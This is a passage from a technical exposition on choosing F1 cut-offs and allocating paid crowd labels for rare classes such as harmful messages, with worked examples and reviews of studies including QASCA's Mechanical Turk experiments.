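The rule helped in all 15 cases, and helped most where the requester cared more about recall. The theory predicts this, since a low α moves the cut-off furthest from 0.5. But these figures are averages over the whole labelling process, including the early stages, when most posteriors were still uncertain. As answers accumulate, posteriors move towards 0 and 1 and fewer items lie between the two cut-offs, so the gain in the finished labels may well have been smaller. Zheng and colleagues don't report that gain separately.

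### When the probabilities are wrong

The proof assumes that the posteriors are correct. If they are miscalibrated, the requester compares wrong probabilities with a wrong cut-off. Miscalibration among items with very low posteriors can be surprisingly harmful because there are so many of them.

Suppose a requester has 10,000 messages: 100 with a posterior of 0.9, 100 with 0.3 and 9,800 with 0.01. Under the rule for F1, the cut-off is 0.287, so the requester returns the top 200 and expects a score of 0.574. Now suppose that the first two groups are calibrated but the large group's true rate is 0.1% rather than 1%. The requester has overestimated the number of harmful messages left out, which made the cut-off too low. With the correct probabilities, the cut-off would be 0.392 and the best list would be the top 100, with a score of 0.783. The list actually returned scores 0.728, so an error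 of less than one percentage point on messages that would be left out either way lowers F1 by over five points.

The opposite error lowers the score less here but is more misleading. If the requester believes the rate in the large group is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they return the top 100 and expect a score of 0.783. The true score is 0.566, which is close to the best possible 0.574 but far below what they expected.

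In both cases the posteriors still rank the messages correctly. Ye and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for an optimal classifier, given the right cut-off. A requester with some trusted labels can therefore fix this kind of miscalibration by adjusting the cut-off or the probabilities.

When raters share mistakes, items can be ranked in the wrong order. In the dark-joke example, where every rater makes the same mistake, a message that all five call harmful has only a 27% chance of being harmful. If only four do, the chance is 99%, because the one dissenting answer shows that the message isn't a dark joke. A calculation that assumes independent errors gives 99% for the unanimous message and 88% for the other, so no cut-off on those posteriors can return the message with four votes and leave out the one with five.

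### When the answers carry no information

The rule can have the odd consequence of returning every item. Suppose the requester knows nothing about individual items, so each has the same posterior b, equal to the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues prove that returning everything then maximises F1. Returning c of the n items gives a score of 2cb/(c + nb), which rises with c. At 1% prevalence, returning everything scores 0.0198, so the cut-off is 0.0099 and every item, with a posterior of 0.01, just passes.

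When all items have the same posterior, F-score* rises with the length of the list for every α below 1, so raising α within that range to favour precision doesn't shorten the list. A requester who applied the rule before collecting any answers, when every message still had the same prior probability, would label them all harmful. If the platform removed whatever the requester returned, it would delete the entire collection.

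Lipton and colleagues came across a real case while assigning subject headings from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms to biomedical articles. They chose the cut-offs to maximise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each term. Their model compressed the text in a way that can lose the signal from very rare words. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the cut-off was a sensible 0.458. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.00047, the cut-off was 0.00023, and the system applied the term to more than a third of the test articles.

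Those assignments did maximise the chosen metric, so the rule worked as intended. The problem was the metric and the decision to average it over terms that the model could not recognise. F1 does not count items that are correctly left out, the omission that Christen and colleagues criticised. Finding one platypus article among thousands of false alarms therefore scores higher than returning nothing, which scores 0. Lipton and colleagues found that under micro F1, which pools the counts for all terms before calculating a single score, the best policy for a rare and unrecognisable term was never to assign it. Micro F1 has the opposite weakness, because performance on rare terms hardly affects it.

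Averaging F1 scores across classes also gives rare classes more influence than it might seem. With prevalences of 50% and 10%, returning everything gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfect labels would raise the average to 0.83 if they covered only the rarer class, but to just 0.59 if they covered only the common one. A requester with several categories of harm should check the score and cut-off for each category before trusting the average.

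The result also depends on how F1 is defined for a set with no positives. Lipton and colleagues assume in their proof that the number of positives is known and above zero. In the earlier example of ten messages, each with a 1% chance of being positive, returning everything has an expected F1 of about 0.02, while returning nothing has an expected F1 of 0.90 under Jansche's convention.

A very low λ* is a sign that the posteriors barely separate positives from negatives, and that the requester would do better to spend money on more answers than to act on the list. Fixing the ratio between the penalties for a miss and a false alarm guards against returning huge numbers of items. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.1, so a message with a 1% chance of being harmful is not returned.

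### Tuning the cut-off on labelled items

A requester who distrusts the posteriors but has a sample of items with known labels can try many cut-offs and keep the one with the highest F1 on the sample. The posteriors then don't need to be calibrated, but when positives are few, the chosen cut-off may have scored highest by chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize.

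If a score is useless and a sample of 5,000 items contains 50 positives, returning everything gives an F1 of 0.0198, which is the best anyone can do in the long run. But there is a 1% chance that the top-ranked item is positive. Returning that item alone would then give an F1 of 0.039 on the sample, and the requester would choose a very high cut-off that finds almost nothing in new data. Other short lists can also beat 0.0198 by chance, which adds to the risk of choosing a bad cut-off.

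Lipton and colleagues show that returning only the top item, if it happens to be positive, can score higher than using the correct cut-off whenever the sample has fewer than (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the prevalence. This limit is 9,900 items at 1% prevalence and 999,000 at 0.1%. They also simulated an uninformative score, with a million labelled items per run and 10,000 runs for each prevalence. As prevalence fell, the tuned cut-off went from returning almost everything to returning almost nothing, even though returning everything was always optimal. They found no such problem when they analysed accuracy, because every item contributes to the estimate whatever the cut-off.

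A useless score is an extreme case, and with good posteriors a short list is much less likely to score best by luck. Ye and colleagues bound how far a tuned classifier can fall short of the best one, but the bound requires a very large sample when positives are rare. For a single cut-off tuned for F1, at 95% confidence, it applies only to samples of at least about 900 items when half are positive, and about 3.6 million when 1% are. These are worst-case figures, so a much smaller sample may be enough in practice.

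A cut-off calculated from the posteriors needs no true labels, but any calibration errors in the posteriors carry over to it. Tuning the cut-off on labelled items avoids those errors, but the result depends on which items happen to be in the sample. With only a handful of known positives, it seems safer to start from the calculated cut-off and use the labels to check for gross miscalibration than to adopt whichever cut-off scored best.

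### Training for the metric instead of thresholding

Ye and colleagues prove that no classifier does better than thresholding the true probabilities. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues argue that thresholding scores from a classifier trained without regard to costs is suboptimal. Both claims can be true because trained classifiers don't usually produce the true probabilities.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, illustrate the problem using a classifier that can only separate two classes with a straight line. Changing the cut-off shifts the line without rotating it. In their simulated example, the best line for an F-score that favours precision has a different slope from the line ordinary training finds, so no cut-off can turn one into the other.

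Their solution extends the idea behind the threshold proof to any metric that is a ratio of two linear functions of the four outcome counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), such as the F-score, the Jaccard index and weighted accuracy. They show that optimising such a ratio is equivalent to minimising a weighted total of errors, with weights that depend on the best attainable score. Since that score is unknown, the algorithm searches for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At each guess, it trains a classifier with the corresponding weights and checks whether the best attainable score is above or below the guess. In practice, they recommend trying a grid of guesses and choosing between them by cross-validation.

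Earlier guarantees for thresholding assumed unlimited data and unrestricted classifiers. Mao and colleagues bound the shortfall for a finite sample and a particular family of classifiers. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose for large neural networks unless the sample is very large.

In their experiments, a small neural network learned to distinguish pairs of classes from three image collections. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an F1 of 0.900, and tuning the cut-off raised it only to 0.904. An earlier method by Puthiya Parambath and colleagues, which adjusts both the costs and the cut-off, reached 0.919, and the new method reached 0.936. The improvement over the earlier method was smaller on the other two collections, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of about one point across five runs. Mao and colleagues say they still need to test the method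 on more imbalanced data, so its value for rare classes is unproven.

The new method adds little when posteriors come directly from raters' answers, because the requester can then return any subset of the items, not just those a family of classifiers could select. The method becomes relevant when a trained model supplies the probabilities, because retraining the model for the chosen metric may bring improvements that changing the cut-off cannot.

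## What one more human label is worth

The threshold rule makes the best use of the answers the requester already has. If the requester can pay for another answer, they must also choose which item to collect it for. A new answer helps only if the requester can act on it, so this choice also depends on the metric.

### Averaging over the possible answers

The value of a label is the expected rise in the metric from obtaining one more judgement on an item. The requester can calculate it before asking the rater:

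1. Work out the probability of each answer the rater could give.
2. For each answer, update the item's posterior and find the best score that any list could then reach.
3. Average those scores, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
4. Subtract the best score that any list can reach now.

A rater who is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages will label the message at 0.35 "harmful" with probability 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38. That answer would raise the posterior to 0.829, and "harmless" would lower it to 0.056. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.38 × 0.829 + 0.62 × 0.056 = 0.35, the same as before the label.

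For any item and any rater, an answer can change the posterior a lot, but the expected change before the answer arrives is zero. When the metric is accuracy, a label therefore has value only if some answer would change the requester's decision.

### The six messages again

The table gives the value of one judgement from the 90% rater on each of the six messages, first for accuracy and then for F-score* with α = 0.5.

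| Posterior now | After "harmful" | After "harmless" | Value for accuracy | Value for F-score* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 0.35 | 0.829 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| 0.2 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.001 |

For three of the messages, one more label has no value under accuracy. A "harmful" answer on the message at 0.05 would still leave it probably harmless, and an unexpected answer on the message at 0.9 or 0.1 would only move it to 0.5, where either label is equally good. In general, one label from a rater who is right 90% of the time can't improve a decision that is already at least 90% certain.

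To maximise accuracy, the requester should send the message at 0.6. To maximise F-score*, they should send the one at 0.35, which is worth about twice as much.

The difference comes from how the two metrics weight errors. If the requester follows the rater's answer on the message at 0.35, the list gains an average of 0.315 harmful messages and 0.065 false alarms. If they follow it on the message at 0.6, the list loses an average of 0.36 false alarms and 0.06 harmful messages. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so the net benefit is 0.25 for the message at 0.35 and 0.30 for the message at 0.6. For these six messages, F1 gives a miss 1.8 times the weight of a false alarm, which changes the benefits to 0.50 and 0.25.

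Uncertainty sampling also picks the message at 0.6, so it chooses the best item for accuracy but not for the F-score. For the F-score, the most valuable item is one right at the cut-off, here 0.357, provided that the collection is large enough that one answer barely moves the cut-off and that the rater's error rates are the same on every item. As a quick rule, a requester could therefore send the rater the item nearest the cut-off instead of the one nearest 0.5.

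Whether a rater is worth paying also depends on the metric. Under accuracy, a rater who is right only 60% of the time has no value on any of the six messages. Under F-score*, the same rater is worth 0.018 on the message at 0.35, because a "harmful" answer raises that message's probability of being harmful to 0.447, well above the cut-off.

Averaging over the possible answers takes slightly more work than simulating one. *Crowdsourced Truth Discovery in the Presence of Hierarchies for Knowledge Fusion* (2019) criticises Zheng and colleagues' system for using sampled answers, which make its estimates erratic, and proposes taking the expectation instead. If the requester drew one random answer for each of the six messages, the message at 0.6 would look better than the one at 0.35 about 36% of the time.

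### When the computed value is negative

F-score* can give a label a negative value, which makes no sense. Suppose two messages each have a posterior of 0.9, and the rater is right 60% of the time. The requester returns both, for an F-score* of 0.9474. One more judgement on either message will change its posterior to 0.931 or 0.857. The requester would still return both, for an F-score* of 0.9559 or 0.9354. The weighted average is 0.9473, so the label appears to be worth about −0.0001.

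The exact expected F-score can't fall on average when a label is added. A requester can always ignore the answer and keep the old list. Averaged over the possible answers, that list's expected score equals its current value, just as the posteriors average to the current probabilities. Choosing the best list after each answer can't do worse. In this example, the exact expected F1 is 0.93 both before and after the label, so the label is worth exactly zero.

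F-score* behaves differently because it is a ratio of two averages. For a fixed list containing the item, a rise in the item's posterior increases the score by less than an equal fall decreases it. For an item left out of the list, a fall increases the score by more than an equal rise decreases it, so a label that would not change the list can still have a small positive value under F-score*. With the same 60% rater, a judgement on the message at 0.05 appears to be worth about 0.000015.

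Errors this small matter only when the requester is choosing between nearly worthless labels, but the approximation can also distort larger values. For the 90% rater, the exact values are 0.067 for the message at 0.35 and 0.055 for the one at 0.6. F-score* leads to the same choice but greatly overstates the gap. It also ranks the message at 0.2 slightly above the one at 0.6, although the exact value for the message at 0.2 is only 0.032. With so few expected positives, the exact calculation is worth the extra computing time.

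### Validation gain

Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani (2015), in *Utility-Theoretic Ranking for Semi-Automated Text Classification*, reached a similar rule from a different starting point. As in Sebastiani's 20-document example, a person corrects a classifier's labels, here by working down a ranked list. They argue that the ranking should consider both how likely each label is to be wrong and how much correcting it would improve the metric. The obvious order, which starts with the documents on which the classifier was least confident, is suboptimal because it considers only how likely a label is to be wrong.

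They call that improvement the validation gain. Correct labels have a gain of zero, since checking them changes nothing. The two kinds of error have separate gains:

- The gain for a false alarm is the rise in F1 from correcting every false alarm, divided by the number of false alarms.
- The gain for a miss is the rise in F1 from correcting every miss, divided by the number of misses.

In one example, a classifier has found 10 positives, missed 20 and raised 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.286. Correcting all the false alarms would raise F1 to 0.5, an average gain of 0.007 per correction, while correcting all the misses would raise it to 0.667, an average gain of 0.019 per correction.

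One method ranks documents by the probability that the label is wrong multiplied by the gain from correcting it. A document labelled negative with a 20% chance of being wrong scores 0.0038, and one labelled positive with a 50% chance of being wrong scores 0.0036. Ranking by lowest confidence would put the positive document first.

The averages understate how much more correcting the next miss raises F1 than correcting the next false alarm does. In this example, correcting one miss raises F1 by 0.024 and correcting one false alarm raises it by 0.004, a ratio of 5.8. Averaged over all the corrections, the ratio is only 2.7. The ratio for the next correction is close to the cost ratio of 6 implied by an F-score of 0.286.

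The number of errors of each kind that the classifier has made is unknown in practice, so Berardi and colleagues estimate it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on most of the training documents and tests it on the rest. They scale the resulting counts to the size of the new collection and add 1 to every count if any is below 1. To get probabilities of error, they pass the classifier's confidence scores through an S-shaped curve, choosing its steepness so that the expected number of positives in the training data matches the real number. When documents can belong to several classes, they rank each document by the sum of its scores for all the classes.

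For the top two of the six messages, adding 1 to the average counts given earlier makes the gain 0.140 for a miss and 0.091 for a false alarm. The message at 0.35 scores 0.35 × 0.140 = 0.049, and the message at 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0.091 = 0.036. This method therefore also sends the message at 0.35 for human labelling.

The method is simpler than calculating the full value of a label because it assumes the checker is always right, so it would give the same ranking for an expert as for someone guessing. It suits a requester whose checkers are much more reliable than the classifier, but not one collecting error-prone answers from a crowd.

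### How much validation gain helps

Berardi and colleagues compare rankings using a measure that doesn't depend on exactly when the person stops. They define error as 1 − F1 and calculate what share of the original error has gone after each document. They then subtract the share that a random order would be expected to remove, such as 10% after 10% of the documents. They average the result over possible stopping points, assuming the person has the same chance of continuing after each document. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random.

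They tested the method on two collections with known labels, using a simulated checker who corrected every error they reached. Reuters-21578 has 3,299 test news stories and 115 categories. OHSUMED has 50,216 test records of medical articles and 97 heart-disease terms. They also split the Reuters test set into 10 and then 100 parts, and made a smaller version of OHSUMED without the 93% of records that had none of the 97 terms. Each collection was labelled by two kinds of classifier, one based on boosting, which combines many simple rules, and the other a support vector machine (SVM). These are the scores when the checker gets through 10% of the documents on average:

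| Collection | Boosting, lowest confidence first | Boosting, validation gain | SVM, lowest confidence first | SVM, validation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.108 | 0.226 | 0.352 | 0.531 |
| Reuters in 10 parts | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.322 | 0.415 |
| Reuters in 100 parts | 0.121 | 0.172 | 0.302 | 0.365 |
| OHSUMED | 0.479 | 0.529 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| OHSUMED, smaller version | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.282 |

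Validation gain performed better in all ten comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. Including results for checkers who check 5% or 20% of the documents on average, the relative improvement ranged from 3% to 402%. The often-quoted range of 16% to 138% comes from an earlier article by Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani, which reports experiments with a 2012 version of the method on a single standard dataset.

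Percentages are a poor way to compare these results, because some baselines were barely better than random. The boosting classifier's score on the smaller OHSUMED collection rose by 374%, an increase of only 0.093, while the SVM's score on Reuters rose by 51%, an increase of 0.179. None of these figures is a percentage rise in F1.

Berardi and colleagues also tested what limited the method. Giving it the true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms made almost no difference for boosting on the full Reuters set (0.222, against 0.226 with estimates), though it helped more on the smallest test sets. Revealing which labels were wrong raised the score to 0.738, so the main limit was the quality of the error probabilities. Berardi and colleagues suspect that the SVM scored higher than boosting on Reuters, despite a lower initial F1, because its confidence scores were a better guide to its mistakes.

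Each correction changes the gains for the remaining documents. In the example with 20 misses, the first correction is worth 0.024 and the last 0.015. Berardi and colleagues found that recalculating the gains after every correction brought no real improvement, though they had expected it to help, and it took about 50 times as long on OHSUMED. On a large collection, one correction changes the gains too little to affect the ranking much.

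In 25 of the 115 Reuters categories, the test set contained no positives, which may have influenced the results. Berardi and colleagues set F1 to 1 when there are no positives and the classifier returns nothing, so in those categories F1 stays at 0 until the checker removes the last false alarm, then jumps to 1. Because they averaged over categories, these jumps count as much as real improvements in categories that contain positives. A requester with one target class should expect the method to help, but not necessarily by as much as reported.

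### When a single label can't change the decision

All these calculations cover only the next label, which can be misleading when it takes several labels to change a decision. When the metric is accuracy, one judgement by the 90% rater on the message at 0.05 is worth nothing. But if the first answer is "harmful" and the requester asks for a second judgement, another "harmful" would raise the posterior to 0.81 and change the decision. On average, this plan adds 0.031 correct labels and takes only 1.14 judgements, because the requester stops if the first answer is "harmless".

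The problem is worse for rare classes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful and raters are right 80% of the time on both classes. A message then needs four "harmful" answers in a row to be more likely harmful than not. A requester who used accuracy and looked only one label ahead would value every label at zero and never buy any. Yet they could send each message to up to four raters, stopping at the first "harmless". If the raters erred independently, this would take about 12,650 judgements and find 41% of the harmful messages with 72% precision, for an F1 of 0.52. The F-score's lower cut-off makes the problem less common but doesn't remove it.

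Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, studied this problem with accuracy as the metric. In their basic model, an unknown share of raters would call each item positive, and the item's true label is the one most raters would give. Before any answers arrive, the model treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

One example has three items and money for one more human label. The first item has two positive labels, so the chance that its true label is positive is 7/8. That chance is 1/2 for the second item, which has one positive and one negative label, and 3/4 for the third, which has a single positive label.

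| Answers so far | Change in certainty if next is positive | Change if next is negative | Expected gain | Best-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | +1/16 | −3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| One of each | +3/16 | +3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| One positive | +1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

With only one label left, the requester's best choice is the second item, because a negative answer for any other item could at most produce a tie.

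With a larger budget, always choosing the item with the highest expected gain fails badly. Chen and colleagues prove that a requester who follows this rule and breaks ties by taking the first item on the list will get one label for each item that starts out tied, then spend the rest of the budget, however large, on the first item. Breaking ties at random avoids this, but the rule then often does little better than choosing items at random.

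*Crowdsourced Truth Discovery* also criticises Zheng and colleagues for ignoring how many answers an item already has. Chen and colleagues' model takes this number into account. An item with one answer each way and an item with 19 each way have the same posterior, a 50% chance of being positive. But in the model, one more label is worth 0.19 on the first and only 0.06 on the second, because the existing answers to the second already show that raters are almost evenly split.

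### The optimistic knowledge gradient

In principle, the requester can find the best plan by working backwards, deciding what to do with the last label in every situation that could arise, then with the second-to-last, and so on. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the budget, so this quickly becomes impossible.

Chen and colleagues instead propose the optimistic knowledge gradient, which ranks items by the gain from the better of the two possible answers (the last column of the table) rather than by the average gain. The tied item still comes first, but the others now have positive scores too. An item's score shrinks towards zero as its answers accumulate but never reaches it, so no item is neglected forever. Chen and colleagues prove that all the labels become correct as the budget grows without limit, provided that most raters would label each item correctly.

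They describe this as the minimum a good method should guarantee, and it doesn't show that the rule works well with a small budget. They report that the rule produced better labels than existing methods for the same budget, on both simulated and real data. *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2015) later compared it with a new rule in simulations of 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, with a budget of 1.2 workers per task. The new rule did consistently better, especially with few tasks. The paper also calculated an upper bound on the performance of any possible method, and in a large simulation the new rule was within 0.03% of the best achievable. Better algorithms would therefore gain almost nothing on data like this, though real raters may not fit the model as closely as simulated ones.

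The optimistic rule works less well for rare classes. On the message at 0.05, the best case for the 90% rater's next answer is "harmless", which raises the certainty of the existing label from 95% to 99.4%. A "harmful" answer lowers certainty, so it adds nothing to the score, even though it would be the first step towards finding a missed positive. Chen and colleagues also warn that starting with every share equally likely doesn't work well when one class is much more common than the other. They suggest a starting assumption that puts extra weight on items nearly all raters would label the same way.

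Another approach is to value an answer by how much it reduces uncertainty about the true label, which is what mutual information measures. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (Zhou, Cabreros and Singh, 2016) uses a variant of mutual information to choose labels. An informative answer then has some value even if it can't change the decision by itself. In the paper's simulations, this noticeably reduced errors when the budget was small and made little difference when it was large. But mutual information doesn't depend on the metric. Under the standard measure, the 90% rater's answer provides 0.51 bits of information on the message at 0.6 and 0.49 bits on the one at 0.35, so the requester would again send the message at 0.6.

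### When to stop buying labels

The simplest rule is to stop when the next label costs more than it is worth, but a requester who looks only one label ahead will sometimes stop too soon. Suppose a judgement costs 20p and each extra correct label is worth £5. For the 90% rater:

- On the message at 0.2, one judgement is worth 50p, so it is worth buying.
- On the message at 0.9, one judgement is worth nothing alone. Buying a second only if the first is "harmless" gives an expected benefit of 36p for an average cost of 24p, so the requester should start.
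- On the message at 0.05, buying a second judgement only if the first is "harmful" gives a benefit of about 16p for an average cost of 23p, so the requester should leave it alone. Allowing for more than two judgements doesn't change this.

A practical check is therefore to calculate the value of short runs of labels and stop only when no run is worth its cost. The optimistic score can't replace this check because it never reaches zero and ignores the less favourable answer. Zhou and colleagues left open how to use their measure for early stopping.

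F1 is harder to put a price on, because the value of a label depends on the size of the collection. If the requester had a thousand copies of the six messages, one judgement on a message at 0.35 would raise F-score* by about 0.00009 instead of 0.074. A rule such as "stop when the next label adds less than 0.001" would then stop the work before any labels were collected, even though together they could make a large difference. It is better to lower the minimum gain in proportion as the collection grows, or to price misses and false alarms directly.

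Often the requester just wants the labels to reach a certain standard. Berardi and colleagues point out that their method can give the person checking the labels a running estimate of the collection's accuracy. This estimate is only as good as the probabilities used to compute it. When raters share a mistake, the computed value of another label falls towards zero, so the requester stops buying labels for the items that everyone has got wrong. The sample sent to a trusted labeller should therefore include items that the stopping rule has marked as finished.

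## Choosing items for the rater who is available

On a crowdsourcing platform, the requester rarely chooses who judges an item. Raters arrive when they like and expect work straight away, so the requester has to pick items for one particular person, with their own error rates, and usually assigns several at once.

Zheng and colleagues built QASCA for this situation. When a rater on Mechanical Turk asks for work, the program excludes items the rater has already judged and looks for the k remaining items whose answers would raise the requester's metric most. With 1,000 items and batches of four, there are about 41 billion possible batches, so it can't try them all.

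### Current and estimated probabilities

The program uses two tables. The first holds the current posterior of every item. The second, which it builds when the rater arrives, holds an estimate of what each posterior would become if this rater judged the item. For each item, the program calculates how likely the rater is to give each answer, draws one answer at random with those probabilities, and updates the posterior as if the rater had given it.

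To score a batch, the program uses the estimated probabilities for the items in the batch and the current probabilities for all other items. The score is the highest value of the metric that any list could reach with those probabilities.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with six questions and a batch of two. The rater is right 75% of the time and has already answered questions 3 and 5.

| Question | Current probability of positive | Imagined answer | Estimated probability | Gain in certainty |
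|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Positive | 0.923 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Positive | 0.818 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Not available | – | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | Positive | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Not available | – | – |
| 6 | 0.30 | Negative | 0.125 | 0.175 |

For accuracy, the choice is easy because each item contributes separately. The last column gives the rise in the probability of the likelier label. For question 6, the probability of the negative label rises from 70% to 87.5%, a gain of 0.175. The program picks the k items with the largest gains, here questions 2 and 4.

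### The nested search for the F-score

With the F-score, an answer to one question can change the cut-off, and so the decision on every other question. The best batch depends on the cut-off, the cut-off depends on the best reachable score, and that score depends on the batch. QASCA handles this circular dependence with nested loops.

The outer loop starts with a guess at the best reachable score and sets the cut-off to α times that guess. The program can then work out which items it would return, with or without the new answers, and calculate how much each candidate would add to the numerator and denominator of F-score*. The inner loop finds the k candidates that give the highest ratio, using Dinkelbach's method, which also finds the best list. That ratio becomes the outer loop's next guess, and the search ends when the guess stops changing.

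In the example, with α = 0.75, the first guess is 0, so the cut-off is 0 and the program returns everything. The best batch is questions 2 and 4, with a score of 0.70. That makes the next cut-off 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Before any new answers, questions 1, 2 and 5 pass this cut-off, so the numerator is 2.3 and the denominator 3.0875. The candidates would change them as follows:

| Question | Added to numerator | Added to denominator | Numerator minus 0.826 × denominator |
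|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.044 | 0.036 |

The inner loop first ignores the denominator, so it picks questions 4 and 2, which score 0.826. It then subtracts 0.826 from each candidate's value for every unit the candidate adds to the denominator. Question 4 now looks much worse, because returning it would lengthen the list. The loop switches to questions 1 and 2, which score 0.832, and another round changes nothing. The outer loop raises the cut-off to 0.624, gets the same pair again and stops.

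Accuracy selects questions 2 and 4, while the F-score with α = 0.75 selects 1 and 2. Zheng and colleagues explain that this α gives more weight to precision, which favours questions likely to end with a high probability of being positive.

The search is fast. In simulations with 2,000 items, the two loops generally needed no more than ten rounds in total, and batch size did not affect the running time. With 10,000 items, the program chose a batch within 0.3 seconds.

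### One imagined answer per item

The weak step is using a single random answer in place of an average over the possible answers. *Crowdsourced Truth Discovery in the Presence of Hierarchies for Knowledge Fusion* criticises this shortcut, and Zheng and colleagues' own example shows how much it can matter.

All three of the imagined answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are positive, and the one to question 6 is negative. None of them goes against the label that was already ahead. If we average over all four combinations of answers to each pair instead, the ranking changes:

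| Pair | F-score* with the imagined answers | Average F-score* over all answers | How often random answers select the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.832 | 0.777 | 36% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.826 | 0.804 | 30% |
| 2 and 6 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.809 | 0.771 | 29% |
| 4 and 6 | 0.791 | 0.772 | 5% |
| 1 and 6 | 0.788 | 0.747 | 0% |

The best pair is questions 2 and 4, the same pair as for accuracy. The program therefore prefers question 1 because of its imagined answer, not because of the emphasis on precision. It selects question 1 if and only if that imagined answer is positive.

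F-score* is 0.745 before the rater answers anything. Choosing a pair by averaging over the possible answers would raise it by 0.059. QASCA's method, which uses a random answer instead, raises it by 0.038 on average, and picking a pair at random raises it by 0.030. In this example, using a random answer loses most of the benefit of choosing.

It also makes the program overestimate its gains. The pair it picks has a predicted gain of 0.088 but adds only 0.032 on average. This is the winner's curse again, since the items with the highest scores tend to be those whose hypothetical answers are too favourable.

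The six-question example probably exaggerates the damage. Even here, the program picks the right pair 61% of the time when the metric is accuracy. An answer that agrees with the leading label adds the most certainty when the item is near 50%, at least if the rater is equally accurate on both labels. A collection of 1,000 items will often have plenty near 50% whose imagined answers agree with the leading label, so the program will still tend to choose uncertain items.

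The random answers may help in two ways. Once every item is more certain than the rater is accurate, the averaged value for accuracy is zero for every item, so a requester looking one label ahead has no reason to prefer one. QASCA still favours the less certain items among those whose answers agree, much as Chen and colleagues' optimistic rule does by design. Random answers also vary the choice when several raters ask for work before any has finished. The program updates the current probabilities only when a rater submits a batch, so without some variation it might send them all the same items. Neither benefit justifies the shortcut for the F-score. There, a requester could keep the search and replace each estimated probability with a proper average over answers, at least when raters take one item at a time.

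### The experiments on Mechanical Turk

Zheng and colleagues tested QASCA on five tasks with known true labels. Two of them, the film posters and the three-way sorting of tweets, had 1,000 questions each and used accuracy as the metric. The other three were the F-score tasks described earlier.

QASCA was compared with the five systems from the test of the threshold rule. CDAS picked at random from the items it had not yet finished with. AskIt! measured uncertainty by entropy, which is greatest when all labels are equally likely. MaxMargin estimated the expected improvement regardless of who the rater was.

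To stop one system from getting better raters than another, the experimenters ran all six in parallel. Whenever a rater asked for work, each system chose four questions. The rater received all 24 in random order for $0.12. Each system bought an average of three answers per item, at a cost of $30 for the 2,000 product pairs and $15 for each of the other tasks. Between 97 and 193 people worked on each task. The final results were:

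| Task | Baseline | CDAS | AskIt! | MaxMargin | ExpLoss | QASCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (accuracy) | 86.40% | 90.20% | 87.90% | 88.00% | 87.30% | 98.30% |
| Tweets, three labels (accuracy) | 72.20% | 73.80% | 72.20% | 73.30% | 72.90% | 84.60% |
| Matching products (α = 0.5) | 71.07% | 73.75% | 71.78% | 72.02% | 71.36% | 85.96% |
| Positive tweets (α = 0.75) | 80.85% | 81.58% | 81.95% | 83.92% | 82.43% | 95.70% |
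| Negative tweets (α = 0.25) | 74.73% | 75.68% | 73.16% | 75.96% | 73.38% | 86.65% |

QASCA beat the next best system by 8.1 to 12.2 percentage points. On product matching it scored 85.96%, against 73.75% for CDAS. The other systems hardly improved on random choice, and on negative tweets AskIt! and ExpLoss did worse than it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ExpLoss keeps requesting answers to inherently ambiguous questions, whereas MaxMargin switches to other questions once further answers stop helping.

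All six systems scored about the same early on, but QASCA pulled ahead as the work went on. It took longer than the others to choose items, but never more than 0.06 seconds.

They also swapped the metrics, using F1 for the two accuracy tasks and accuracy for the three F-score tasks. QASCA again came first on all five.

### What the gap can be credited to

Zheng and colleagues gave the threshold rule to every system on the F-score tasks, so the rule doesn't explain the gap. Better raters don't explain it either, because the same people worked for all six systems. The differences are also too large to come from which items happened to be in the test, since the standard error from sampling items is about one point with 1,000 items and accuracy around 90%.

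QASCA's lead was nearly as large on the accuracy tasks as on the F-score tasks, even though its rivals' focus on uncertain items already suits accuracy. This casts doubt on Zheng and colleagues' explanation that the gain comes from choosing items to suit the metric. A direct test would have compared QASCA's accuracy rule with its F-score rule on an F-score task. The swapped experiments don't do this, because QASCA always chose items for the metric it was scored on.

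Knowing who the rater is may matter more. QASCA uses the rater's estimated error rates when choosing items, and MaxMargin explicitly doesn't. QASCA's late lead fits this explanation, since the error-rate estimates improve as answers come in.

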